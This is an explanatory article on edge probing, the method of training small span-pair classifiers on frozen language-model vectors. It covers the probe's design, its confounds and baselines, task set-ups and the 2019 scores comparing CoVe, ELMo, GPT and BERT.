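# Edge Probing: Do Span-Pair Probes Show What Language Models Know or What the Probes Learn?

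## What is a probe, and why is its score hard to interpret?

Edge probing is a method for finding out what a language model has learned about the structure of sentences. A researcher runs a sentence through a trained model, takes the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes for one or two phrases, and trains a small classifier to identify the phrase's type or the relation between the two phrases. Training the classifier does not change the model. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced and named the method. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether a classifier's success on new sentences shows that the model had already learned the structure.

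### Tokens, layers and vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. At this stage, a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which compute new vectors for every token by mixing in information from other tokens. The smaller standard version of BERT, a model Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token. In the probing literature, an "encoder" is the pretrained network whose internal vectors a researcher examines, and a "contextual representation" is the vector it computes for a token. That vector depends on the whole sentence in BERT, but only on that token and the ones before it in left-to-right models such as the GPT series.

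The word "play" shows the difference. GloVe, an older method, gives each word a single fixed vector, and its nearest neighbours for "play" are words like "game", "players" and "football", with almost nothing related to theatre. Peters and colleagues (2018) presented ELMo, an early contextual encoder, in *Deep contextualized word representations* and looked up neighbours for "play" in particular sentences. For a sentence about a fielder's spectacular play on a ground ball, the nearest match was another "play" from a sentence praising a baseball player. For a sentence about someone signing up for a Broadway play, it was one from a sentence about a successful production and the talent to fill its roles.

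Looking at a vector's neighbours works when a reader can spot the property in a list. It helps less with questions such as whether the vector for "play" encodes that the word is the object of its verb. To answer those, researchers train a classifier on labelled examples.

### The labels and the scores

The labels come mostly from linguistics. Human annotators work through a collection of texts and mark the structure of each sentence by hand. Researchers call the result gold annotation and treat it as the correct answer, although annotators do make mistakes. The main kinds of annotation can all be shown on one sentence, "Disney hired Maria because she draws well":

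| Annotation | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tag | The word class of a token | "draws" is a verb |
| Constituent | The type of phrase that a run of tokens forms | "draws well" is a verb phrase |
| Dependency | The grammatical function linking a word to the word it depends on | "Maria" is the object of "hired" |
| Named entity | The kind of thing a name refers to | "Disney" is an organisation |
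| Semantic role | The part a phrase plays in the event a verb describes | "Disney" does the hiring, "Maria" is the one hired |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "Maria" and "she" do |

Dependencies and semantic roles look alike here, but they differ when the sentence is passive. In "Maria was hired by Disney", Maria becomes the grammatical subject but is still the person hired. A classifier that has only learned "the subject is the one who acts" will wrongly label her as the one who did the hiring.

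Two measures of success recur. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. It misleads when one answer is much commoner than the other, as in coreference, where most pairs of expressions in a text refer to different things. Suppose that 10 pairs out of 100 corefer. A classifier that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 90% and has found nothing. F1 guards against this by combining precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that the classifier finds):

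$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If 10 of 100 examples are truly "yes", a classifier that labels 12 examples "yes" and is right about 8 of them has a precision of 8/12, a recall of 8/10 and an F1 of about 0.73. Its accuracy is 94%. A classifier that labels every example "no" has an F1 of zero. Tenney and colleagues report F1 for all their tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

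### Where probes came from

A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from an encoder's vectors alone. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the setup with two functions. The encoder $f$ maps a text $x$ to an output, such as the next word, and computes the vectors $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$ along the way. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a label $z$, such as "noun". The encoder is trained first, on its own data and task, and the probe is trained afterwards on annotated examples.

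The word "probe" in this sense comes from work on images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a separate classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network. Each classifier computed

$$\text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where $h_k$ is the vector at layer $k$, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers that the probe learns, and softmax turns the results into probabilities for the possible labels. This is a linear classifier, about the simplest kind there is: it weighs up the entries of the vector and cannot combine them in more elaborate ways. In ResNet-50, a standard network for sorting photographs into classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw image to 31% after the last block of layers.

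Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, which measure something without changing it. For the same reason, researchers freeze the encoder while training a probe. Training normally uses a classifier's errors to adjust every layer beneath it. If this changed the encoder, its vectors would shift to suit the new labels, and the score would describe the altered network rather than the original.

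Several groups in language research reached the same idea independently. Belinkov traces it to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight probed a neural translation system for the grammar of its source language. Neural systems lacked the grammatical components that engineers could inspect in older systems, so it was an open question what they had learned.

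Researchers then probed vectors that represent whole sentences. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, tested three ways of making them. Two averaged the word vectors, and the third, Skip-Thought, used a network that processes the words in order. With 1,000 training sentences and 500 test sentences, a linear classifier could tell without error from any of the three whether a sentence contained the word "school". In a harder task, every sentence contained the word, and the classifier had to tell whether the school did something or had something done to it. The two averaging methods scored 48.0% and 48.6%, no better than chance, and Skip-Thought scored 91.2%. Averaging discards word order, so this gap is expected, and it is good evidence that a probe can detect a real difference between representations.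 It is weaker evidence that Skip-Thought represents roles, because the sentences varied only between active and passive, and Ettinger and colleagues point out that fairly simple rules about word order would have been enough.

With ELMo and BERT, researchers turned to the vectors of individual words. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, ran linear probes on seventeen tasks, some about single words and some about pairs. On the ten tasks where they could compare with earlier systems, the larger BERT model averaged 85.1, compared with 59.9 for GloVe's fixed vectors. Edge probes, introduced around the same time, extend the idea from words to phrases of any length.

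These encoders are far smaller than current language models and are now of historical interest, but probing is still in use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the peak of this work to between 2016 and 2019 but still discuss probes at length. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probing classifiers as the primary tool for finding out what a model's internal vectors encode.

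### What a high score could mean

Belinkov asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high, and one cannot tell from the number alone. He writes the score as $\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$ because it depends on the probe $g$, the encoder $f$, the data $\mathcal{D}_O$ that trained the encoder, and the data $\mathcal{D}_P$ that trained and tested the probe. Researchers usually want to read the score as a fact about $f$.

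A probe's score is easier to interpret beside a baseline. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, a probe on the larger BERT model tagged parts of speech with 96.7% accuracy, and a probe on GloVe vectors, which carry no information about the surrounding sentence, reached 90.5%. Most words nearly always belong to the same class, so most of the task needs no context. The interesting part of BERT's score is therefore the roughly six points above GloVe's. Not all of the gain over a simple baseline comes from the encoder's training, either. Alain and Bengio put probes on a network for recognising handwritten digits before it was trained, and its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

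Another possible source of the score is the classifier itself, which learns from thousands of labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that as long as the vectors preserve the whole input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. If an encoder only spelled out the sentence in numbers, a large enough probe could still learn grammar from the annotated examples and score very well, but that score would be due entirely to what the probe had learned. To address this, Hewitt and Liang tested how well the same probe learns labels assigned at random.

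A simple probe can miss information that is in the vectors, so simpler is not always better. When Liu and colleagues tested ELMo on detecting grammatical errors, a linear probe scored 29.4 and a small neural network scored 47.5. They give two possible reasons for a low score: the vectors lack the information, or the probe lacks the capacity to extract it. The higher score doesn't clearly show which reason applies here, because the larger probe could also have learned more of the task on its own.

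Test data can also contain regularities that let a classifier answer correctly without having learned anything about the property. Ettinger and colleagues cite an example from SICK, a widely used set of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. In 86.4% of the contradicting pairs, the presence of a negation was enough to identify the contradiction. They advised building test sets in which the same words appear under both labels, such as "the professor recommended the student" and "the student recommended the professor". Most probing work has instead used ordinary annotated text, which has not been balanced in this way. The problem persists, and *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may actually be identifying the specific word and getting the category as a by-product.

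*Representation in large language models* (2025) offers a partial defence of probes. It discusses Levinstein and Herrmann's probes for whether a statement is true, which did badly on negated statements even after training on the positive versions. The probes seemed to have detected something that correlates with truth in the training set but not elsewhere. The paper argues that a successful probe still shows that the vectors carry information correlated with the property. This is correct, but most people have wanted a probe to show much more than that.

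### Three meanings of "the model knows"

A probe's score is hard to interpret partly because the conclusions drawn from it are vague. Belinkov notes that papers speak of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of representations, often without defining these terms. The claim that a model knows which phrase is the agent of a verb could mean that this information is present in the vectors, that it is easy to extract from them, or that the model uses it.

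Presence is the weakest claim, and for a good encoder it is close to trivial. The standard measure is mutual information, written $I(z;h)$: the amount by which seeing the vector $h$ reduces one's uncertainty about the label $z$. A theorem called the data-processing inequality guarantees that processing cannot create information, so that

$$I(z;h) \le I(z;x)$$

and no vector computed from a sentence $x$ can contain more about the label than the sentence itself did. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, added that, under a mild assumption, vectors from encoders such as BERT contain exactly as much. On this reading BERT "knows" the agent of every verb, and so does a printed page.

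An encoder can rearrange information to make it easier to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the picture would warn a person in time to escape. It is therefore more interesting to claim that information is easy to extract than that it is present, but ease always depends on who or what is extracting it. It can also depend on how the question is phrased. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes scored only 62–75% when they had to identify whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate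 one set of labels into the other, so the difference in scores came from how well each set matched the model's representation of the board.

Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use. Formation is the step from the input to a vector from which a probe can recover a property, and use is the step from that vector to the model's output. A probe tests only formation, because it produces its own answer from the vector and the model's output doesn't affect the score. To show use, a researcher has to intervene by changing or removing the relevant part of the vector, running the rest of the model, and checking whether the output changes as expected. A property can be easy to extract and still have no effect on the model's output. It may be a side effect of something else the model needs, such as the identity of the word.

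Much of the evidence since 2019 bears on only one of these claims. Arguments from mutual information address whether the property is present. Tests with random labels, and measurements of how much effort a probe needs to reach its score, address how easily the property can be extracted and how much the probe itself contributes to the result. Work on cleaned-up test sets is a prerequisite for testing all three claims, because a probe that relies on a giveaway in the data may reveal little about the property. Only interventions test whether the model uses the property, and it could fail to do so even when a probe's score is perfect.

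## How does an edge probe work?

Edge probing treats linguistic annotation as a graph in which labelled lines, called edges, join the phrases of a sentence. In "I eat strawberry ice cream", an edge joins the verb "eat" to "strawberry ice cream", and its label marks the phrase as the thing eaten. Tenney and colleagues broke eight kinds of annotation into edges so that a single classifier design could handle all of them. The probe labels each edge independently of the others in the sentence.

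### The labelled edge

Formally, a sentence is a list of tokens $T = [t_0, t_1, \dots, t_n]$, and a labelled edge is

$$\{s^{(1)}, s^{(2)}, L\}$$

where $s^{(1)}$ and $s^{(2)}$ are spans and $L$ is a set of labels. A span $[i, j)$ starts at token $i$ and stops just before token $j$. Counting from zero, "eat" is $[1,2)$ and "strawberry ice cream" is $[2,5)$. The set $L$ for this edge contains one label, A1. In PropBank, the scheme behind these semantic role labels, A0 usually marks whoever acts and A1 whoever or whatever the action affects. $L$ can also be empty or contain several labels, because some tasks attach several properties to the same pair.

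Parts of speech, phrase types and entity types each concern a single span, so $s^{(2)}$ is missing and "edge" is a slightly odd word for these tasks. In *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen and Gao (2021) call it "vertex probing" when a classifier labels each token individually.

### From two phrases to a role

The probe takes its input vectors from a frozen encoder. BERT-base, the smaller BERT, produces 13 vectors for each token, one from its table of word pieces and one from each layer. In the version that did best on average, Tenney and colleagues combined these into a single vector $e_i$ by scalar mixing, a weighted average whose weights the probe learns.

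The probe then shrinks each vector to 256 numbers with a linear projection:

$$e_i^{(k)} = A^{(k)} e_i + b^{(k)}$$

Here $k$ is 1 for the first span and 2 for the second, and each span has its own matrix $A^{(k)}$ and offset $b^{(k)}$. Separate projections let the probe extract different information from the verb and from its argument.

A span can have any number of tokens, but the classifier needs an input of fixed size. The probe therefore computes a score for each token in the span, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum:

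$$z_i^{(k)} = W_{\text{att}}^{(k)} e_i^{(k)}, \qquad a_i^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(z_i^{(k)})}{\sum_{m \in s^{(k)}} \exp(z_m^{(k)})}, \qquad r^{(k)} = \sum_{i \in s^{(k)}} a_i^{(k)} e_i^{(k)}$$

This is called attention pooling. $W_{\text{att}}^{(k)}$ is a row of 256 learned numbers. If the scores for "strawberry", "ice" and "cream" are 0, 0 and 1, their weights are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, so the phrase's vector depends mostly on "cream". The span "eat" has one token, which gets a weight of 1, so pooling leaves its vector unchanged.

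Next, the probe joins the two span vectors end to end, which gives 512 numbers, and feeds them to a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network. A final layer produces one probability for each possible label:

$$h = \text{MLP}([r^{(1)}; r^{(2)}]), \qquad P(\text{label}_\ell = 1) = \sigma(Wh + b)_\ell, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$, called a sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The semantic role task has 66 labels, so the probe outputs 66 probabilities, which need not add up to 1. Training pushes the one for A1 towards 1 and the other 65 towards 0 by minimising the binary cross-entropy

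$$-\sum_{\ell} \left[ y_\ell \log p_\ell + (1 - y_\ell) \log (1 - p_\ell) \right]$$

where $p_\ell$ is the predicted probability and $y_\ell$ is 1 for the labels in $L$ and 0 for the rest. If the probe gives A1 a probability of 0.9, that label adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it would add 2.30.

Most work on semantic roles uses a softmax instead, which makes the label probabilities sum to 1. Tenney and colleagues chose separate sigmoids to analyse each label, or group of labels, independently, but this means the probe can give a phrase two incompatible roles, or none. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, used the same suite of tasks but kept binary cross-entropy only for those where an edge can have several labels.

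In effect, the probe takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors over each span and passes the two averages to an ordinary small network. Because the pooling weights add up to 1, projecting the tokens before averaging them gives the same result as projecting their average. No non-linearity separates the projection from the first layer of the MLP, so the two could be merged.

Tenney and colleagues trained this network with Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights step by step, starting from a learning rate (step size) of 0.0001. Each step used 32 sentences, or 32 predicates for semantic roles, and they capped the gradient norm at 5. They checked the probe on validation data every 1,000 steps (every 100 for three of the small datasets), halved the learning rate after five checks without improvement, and stopped after twenty. jiant's *Edge Probing*, the documentation for the released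 code, gives a training time of about four minutes for a small dataset and a small encoder on a single older graphics card.

These settings affect the scores. In *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020) reused the setup with a learning rate five times as high, which brought non-trivial gains. The same design could therefore probably score a little higher on the same vectors than it did in 2019.

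### Why the probe has no access to other words

The probe receives only the vectors inside the two spans, not the spans' positions in the sentence. With fixed word vectors, the spans "pushed" and "Mary" give the probe the same input in "Mary pushed John" as in "John pushed Mary", so no classifier of any size could tell whether Mary did the pushing. If a probe succeeds with BERT's vectors, the vectors for "pushed" and "Mary" must carry information about the rest of the sentence.

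A probe with access to every word could work out the answer from the word order, so we would learn much less about the encoder from its score. Probes of whole-sentence vectors have a related problem, which Tenney and colleagues give as a reason for probing tokens directly. A sentence vector combines all the words, so a researcher can't easily tell whether the information was at the phrase of interest or spread over the whole sentence. Tenney and colleagues relaxed the restriction in one baseline, which replaces the projection with a layer that combines each fixed word vector with its one or two neighbours on either side. This baseline shows roughly how much a probe can achieve with nearby words alone.

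The same logic applies to single spans. *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein, 2021) gives the example "the Met is closing soon", where "Met" is a museum and not the past tense of "meet". Only "the" and "is" reveal this, so a probe that receives just the vector for "Met" can identify the right meaning only if the encoder has added information from those words to the vector. In a left-to-right model, the vector for "Met" can reflect "the" but not "is", which comes later. Edge probes therefore put left-to-right models at a disadvantage whenever the useful context follows the span.

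For some edges, the restriction makes little difference because the spans contain the answer. As Toshniwal and colleagues note, prepositional phrases nearly always begin with a preposition, so "in 1966" is easy to classify without any context. Similarly, "ice cream" is unlikely to be the one eating in any sentence. Researchers therefore compare against a probe on context-free vectors, called the lexical baseline.

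### What the given spans leave untested

An edge probe gets its spans from the gold annotation and only labels them. A complete system for semantic role labelling also has to find the verbs, find the phrases that belong to each verb, and make sure that the labels fit together.

The sentences in OntoNotes, the annotated collection behind most of the tasks, average 19 tokens. A sentence of that length has $19 \times 20 / 2 = 190$ possible spans, and the annotation marks about 16 constituents per sentence. The probe is trained and tested on those 16 and never has to reject the others. Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) remark in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* that this substantially simplifies tasks such as semantic role labelling. Tenney and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with those of systems that both find and label spans.

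Toshniwal and colleagues filled part of this gap with two more tasks. In constituent detection, the probe distinguishes real constituents from random spans of the same length. In mention detection, it picks out expressions that refer to something, with five random spans for every real one. Both tasks still give the probe a list of candidates, and most random spans are probably easier to reject than the near misses a full system has to handle.

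Edge probing also doesn't test whether labels are consistent with each other, because it scores each edge separately. The probe can give one verb two agents, and it can link "Obama" to "the president" and "the president" to "he" while labeling "Obama" and "he" as not coreferent. Some full systems prevent such results with structured decoding, which chooses the best combination of labels for the whole sentence. Zhang, Strubell and Hovy (2021), in *Comparing Span Extraction Methods for Semantic Role Labeling*, observe that the benefits of this step have become less clear now that systems build on pretrained encoders. That might mean that contextual representations already make labels more consistent, but edge probing scores can't show whether they do.

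### Eight tasks as edges

The table shows how Tenney and colleagues set up the eight tasks. Coreference and semantic proto-roles each have two datasets. A target is one edge to label.

| Task | First span | Second span | Source of the data | Labels | Training targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | A token | None | OntoNotes | 48 | 2,070,382 |
| Constituents | A phrase | None | OntoNotes | 30 | 1,851,590 |
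| Dependencies | A token | The word it depends on | English Web Treebank | 49 | 203,919 |
| Named entities | A name | None | OntoNotes | 18 | 128,738 |
| Semantic roles | A predicate | Its argument | OntoNotes | 66 | 598,983 |
| Coreference | A mention | Another mention | OntoNotes | 2 | 207,830 |
| Coreference (Winograd) | A mention | Another mention | Definite Pronoun Resolution | 2 | 1,787 |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | A predicate | Its argument | Penn Treebank | 18 | 7,611 |
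| Proto-roles (SPR2) | A predicate | Its argument | English Web Treebank | 20 | 4,925 |
| Relations | A mention | Another mention | SemEval 2010 | 19 | 6,851 |

These counts are from jiant, which describes the table in the original paper as "wrong in several entries". For example, the paper lists 248,000 training targets for OntoNotes coreference, about 40,000 too many. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) reports the same corrected figure as jiant.

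The 66 semantic role labels include 6 core roles, such as A0 and A1, and 21 non-core roles, such as purpose, cause and negation. The other 39 cover references back to an argument and continuations of a split argument. For example, in "granted the right earlier this year to ship sugar", "to ship sugar" is a continuation. These 39 labels make up only about 3% of the training targets, and Tenney and colleagues exclude them from the reported score.

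$L$ has to be a set because of proto-roles, for which annotators recorded several properties of each argument instead of assigning it one role. In "The main reason is Google is more accessible to the global community", the edge between the first "is" and "The main reason" has five labels, including that the argument existed before, during and after the event. Relation labels also encode direction. "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure" expresses a cause-effect relation in which the second entity is the cause, and the reverse order would have a different label.

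Coreference needs an extra step because OntoNotes only marks the pairs that corefer. Tenney and colleagues generate the negative examples by taking every other pair of mentions. For example, in the sentence "Maria told John that she liked his drawing", the mentions "Maria", "John", "she" and "his" form six pairs. "Maria" and "she" corefer, as do "John" and "his", so the other four pairs become negative examples. If an annotator has overlooked a link, this procedure wrongly labels that pair as negative. The examples are single sentences, so the task leaves out links between sentences, such as a pronoun whose antecedent is in the previous sentence.

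For this task, the code's documentation recommends the F1 of the "yes" label because the many negative pairs cannot inflate it. The Winograd data has equal numbers of positive and negative pairs and was designed to be harder. For example, in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", grammar alone does not determine whether "they" refers to the characters or the audiences.

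### Matching spans to an encoder's tokens

Annotators and encoders often split text differently. In the annotation, "I don't like pineapples." has the tokens

`I | do | n't | like | pineapples | .`

and "pineapples" is $[4,5)$. An encoder might split the word into "pinea" and "pples", which makes the span two tokens long. Even a part-of-speech probe, whose spans are single words, therefore needs pooling.

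Tenney and colleagues realign the spans automatically. They join the encoder's tokens into a string and compare it with the original text byte by byte, using Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. This gives a table $\tilde{A}$ that matches the bytes of the two strings. Two more tables record which bytes belong to which token, $U$ for the encoder's tokens and $V$ for the annotators'. Multiplying the three gives a match between tokens:

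$$A = U \tilde{A} V^{T}$$

The original span becomes a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each token inside it. Multiplying this list by $A$ marks the corresponding encoder tokens, and the new span runs from the first marked token to the last. For "pineapples" the result is $[4,6)$. The paper prints $[5,7)$, which would be correct if the encoder put a start-of-sentence marker at position 0. The method is a heuristic, and a single wrong match to a distant token would stretch the span to include all the tokens in between.

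### How large is the probe?

For semantic roles on BERT-base, the formulas above give the following number of learned parameters:

| Part of the probe | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two projections | 2 × (768 × 256 + 256) | 393,728 |
| Two attention scorers | 2 × 256 | 512 |
| Hidden layer of the MLP | 512 × 256 + 256 | 131,328 |
| Layer normalisation | 2 × 256 | 512 |
| Output layer | 256 × 66 + 66 | 16,962 |
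| Scalar mixing | 13 weights and a scale | 14 |
| **Total** | | **543,056** |

This assumes that the MLP has one hidden layer of 256 units. Tenney and colleagues describe a two-layer MLP followed by a sigmoid output layer, which could also mean two hidden layers. One hidden layer is more likely, given how later papers describe the design. Toshniwal and colleagues, who borrowed it, use a linear layer, a tanh function, layer normalisation (which rescales the values), dropout, and a second linear layer that produces the label scores. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also describe the original probe as having a single hidden layer. A second hidden layer would add 65,792 parameters, for a total of about 609,000.

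On either reading, the probe has about one parameter for each of its 599,000 training targets. In ordinary linear regression, a model with as many parameters as examples can generally fit any labels, including random ones. Tenney and colleagues say they designed the probe to have limited expressive power, but they mostly limited which words it can access. The probe is large enough that it could plausibly learn much of the task from the annotated examples.

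The ratio doesn't show that the probe has memorised its training examples. It overstates the probe's flexibility somewhat, because merging the projections with the hidden layer, as described above, would leave only about 412,000 parameters. Early stopping and dropout also discourage memorisation. In Toshniwal and colleagues' version, dropout switches off a random 30% of the hidden values during training. Memorised examples also only help with test examples that closely resemble them. If the probe applies a general rule instead, a parameter count can't show whether it learned that rule from the annotation or the encoder had already learned it.

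The ratio of parameters to training targets also differs greatly between tasks. A part-of-speech probe has about 276,000 parameters and more than seven training targets per parameter. On the Winograd data, the probe has nearly 300 parameters per target, so a low score there could easily mean that it had too few examples to learn to read the vectors.

### Different ways to represent a span

Later researchers have changed nearly every part of the design. Toshniwal and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of pooling methods, testing six of them on eight encoders and six tasks. Those encoders are old, but researchers still have to choose a pooling method with newer ones.

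| Method | Vector for the span | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean of the token vectors | 256 |
| Attention | Mean with learned weights | 256 |
| Max | Largest value in each dimension | 256 |
| Endpoint | First and last token, joined | 512 |
| Diff-sum | Sum and difference of the first and last token, joined | 512 |
| Coherent | Part of the first token, part of the last, and one number for how well the remaining parts match | 241 |

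With a frozen encoder, methods that use the ends of the span did better on constituents, and methods that use all its tokens did better on coreference. The ends of a phrase often show its grammatical type, but what it refers to usually depends on its main noun, which can be anywhere in the span. The endpoint method also has longer vectors, which make the MLP larger, but size can't be the whole explanation because the coherent method did well on the same tasks with the shortest vectors of all. Max pooling was the most reliable choice across tasks.

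On constituent labelling, average pooling was more than 10 points behind the best pooling method. All the methods received the same frozen vectors, so the gap was entirely due to the probe. When Toshniwal and colleagues trained the encoder along with the classifier, the gap shrank to less than half a point, presumably because the encoder could adapt to the pooling method. They found that the choice of pooling method mattered more than the choice of encoder when the encoder was frozen. This complicates edge probing, whose main use is to compare encoders. Samuel and colleagues left constituents out of their edge probing tests because the results varied too much.

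An overall score can also hide differences between labels. Compared with max pooling, the endpoint method recovered 6.1 percentage points more of the clauses that begin with words like "that", but 15.7 points fewer of the inverted sentences, such as "notes Huang frankly". Inverted sentences often begin and end with the same kinds of words as verb phrases.

Attention pooling, the original choice, was among the best methods for coreference but did worse than a plain average on mention detection. Toshniwal and colleagues started the attention weights at zero, which is equivalent to averaging, so learning the weights reduced performance on mention detection. The more flexible probe was worse at finding information that was available to both.

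Zhou and colleagues simplify the probe by representing each span by its first token. For "strawberry ice cream", this is the vector for "strawberry". In BERT, that vector can carry information about the next two words. In a left-to-right model it can't, so the probe's input wouldn't show that the phrase is about ice cream and not a strawberry. The last token would be a better choice for such models. Ji, Yang and Tu (2023), in *Improving Span Representation by Efficient Span-Level Attention*, instead let the spans of a sentence exchange information before classification. That makes sense for a practical system, but it would give a probe information from words outside the two spans.

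### Combining the spans and choosing a classifier

Ray Choudhury and Kalra average the tokens in each span and then average the two spans as well. The result is the same if the spans change places:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r^{(1)} + r^{(2)}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(r^{(2)} + r^{(1)})$$

The classifier's input therefore doesn't mark which span is the predicate and which is the argument. This may do little harm for semantic roles, since the predicate is usually a verb and the vectors probably encode that. It is a bigger problem for relations, where the label depends on which entity comes first, and for dependencies between two nouns. Order doesn't matter for coreference, which is symmetrical. Joining the vectors end to end, as Tenney and colleagues do, preserves the order.

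Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein also join the vectors, but they describe their classifier as a single linear layer. A linear classifier has a basic weakness with pairs, because it can only add up a contribution from each span:

$$\text{score} = u(s^{(1)}) + v(s^{(2)}) + c$$

In "Maria told John that she liked his drawing", the scores for Maria–she and John–his should be positive, and those for Maria–his and John–she should be negative. But the first two scores have the same sum as the last two, since both sums contain $u(\text{Maria})$, $u(\text{John})$, $v(\text{she})$, $v(\text{his})$ and $2c$. A linear probe must therefore get at least one of the four pairs wrong, however good the encoder is. A hidden layer removes this limit because it can combine the two spans in ways other than a sum. Poor coreference results from a linear probe are therefore weak evidence that the encoder lacks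 the information. A linear probe is less able to memorise the task but can miss information, so Chen and Gao ran both a linear probe and an MLP with one hidden layer.

*Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* shows how hard it can be to separate the probe from the representation. Zhou and colleagues inserted extra trained layers between the frozen encoder and the classifier. Plain MLP layers consistently raised the scores, while layers that only passed information along the sentence's grammatical structure tended to lower them. The researchers conclude that MLPs improve the linguistic knowledge captured in the representations. However, the extra layers learned from the same labelled examples as the classifier, so the result could just as well be described as a larger probe scoring higher.

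The last choice is which of the encoder's layers to use. Besides scalar mixing, Tenney and colleagues tried joining the top layer to the context-free word vector. This doubles the input length and brings the semantic role probe to about 936,000 parameters, but scalar mixing scored 1 to 3 points higher on average. They attribute its higher scores to useful information in the middle layers, which the top layer may have partly lost. The exact weights seem to matter less than having those layers available. When Toshniwal and colleagues replaced the learned weights with a plain average of all layers, coreference probes with attention pooling lost only 0.6 points on average. Ray Choudhury and colleagues found no significant difference between the options and used the top layer joined to the first layer's output.

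## What have edge probes found across tasks?

The best-known edge probing results describe encoders from 2017 and 2018. Tenney and colleagues concluded from these results that the models represent syntax better than higher-level semantics. Their data partly support this conclusion, but how much depends on how one measures improvement and which tasks count as semantic. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover some larger models, but none of those discussed below repeats the full original comparison.

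### The 2019 results

Tenney and colleagues compared four kinds of encoder. CoVe's vectors come from a network trained to translate English into German. ELMo combines two language models, one reading left to right and one right to left. CoVe and ELMo use recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. GPT (the first model in that series) and BERT are transformers, in which a token can draw directly on other tokens at any distance. GPT was trained to predict the next word, and BERT was trained to fill in hidden words using the context on both sides. BERT-large has 24 layers, twice as many as BERT-base.

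The table gives F1 scores on the test data, with scalar mixing for GPT and BERT. Core roles include A0 and A1, and non-core roles include purpose and cause.

| Task | CoVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 94.0 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | 81.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | 83.6 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| Named entities | 90.3 | 95.6 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
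| Core roles | 81.0 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| Non-core roles | 78.8 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | 79.2 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 90.2 | 91.4 |
| Coreference (Winograd) | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 54.9 | 61.4 |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 77.1 | 84.8 | 83.1 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 80.2 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Relations | 60.6 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| **Average** | 78.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 87.3 |

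The 95% confidence intervals are about ±1 point for proto-roles, ±3 points for Winograd coreference (±6 for BERT-large), and ±0.5 points or less for the other tasks. The average counts semantic roles as one task.

BERT improved most clearly on ordinary coreference, where the larger version scored 7.4 points above ELMo and eliminated almost half of ELMo's errors. GPT also beat ELMo on this task, although the two were level on average across tasks. One possible reason is that transformers can link distant mentions more easily. Another is that a pronoun usually follows the expression it refers to, so GPT loses little by working from left to right.

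The Winograd pronouns were much harder. Guessing should score around 50, and every encoder except BERT-large scored below 55. BERT-large averaged 61.4 over five runs, with an interval from roughly 55 to 67, but some runs scored in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s. Each run trained on a different random 80% of fewer than 2,000 examples, so the score may depend as much on which examples the probe trained on as on what BERT represents.

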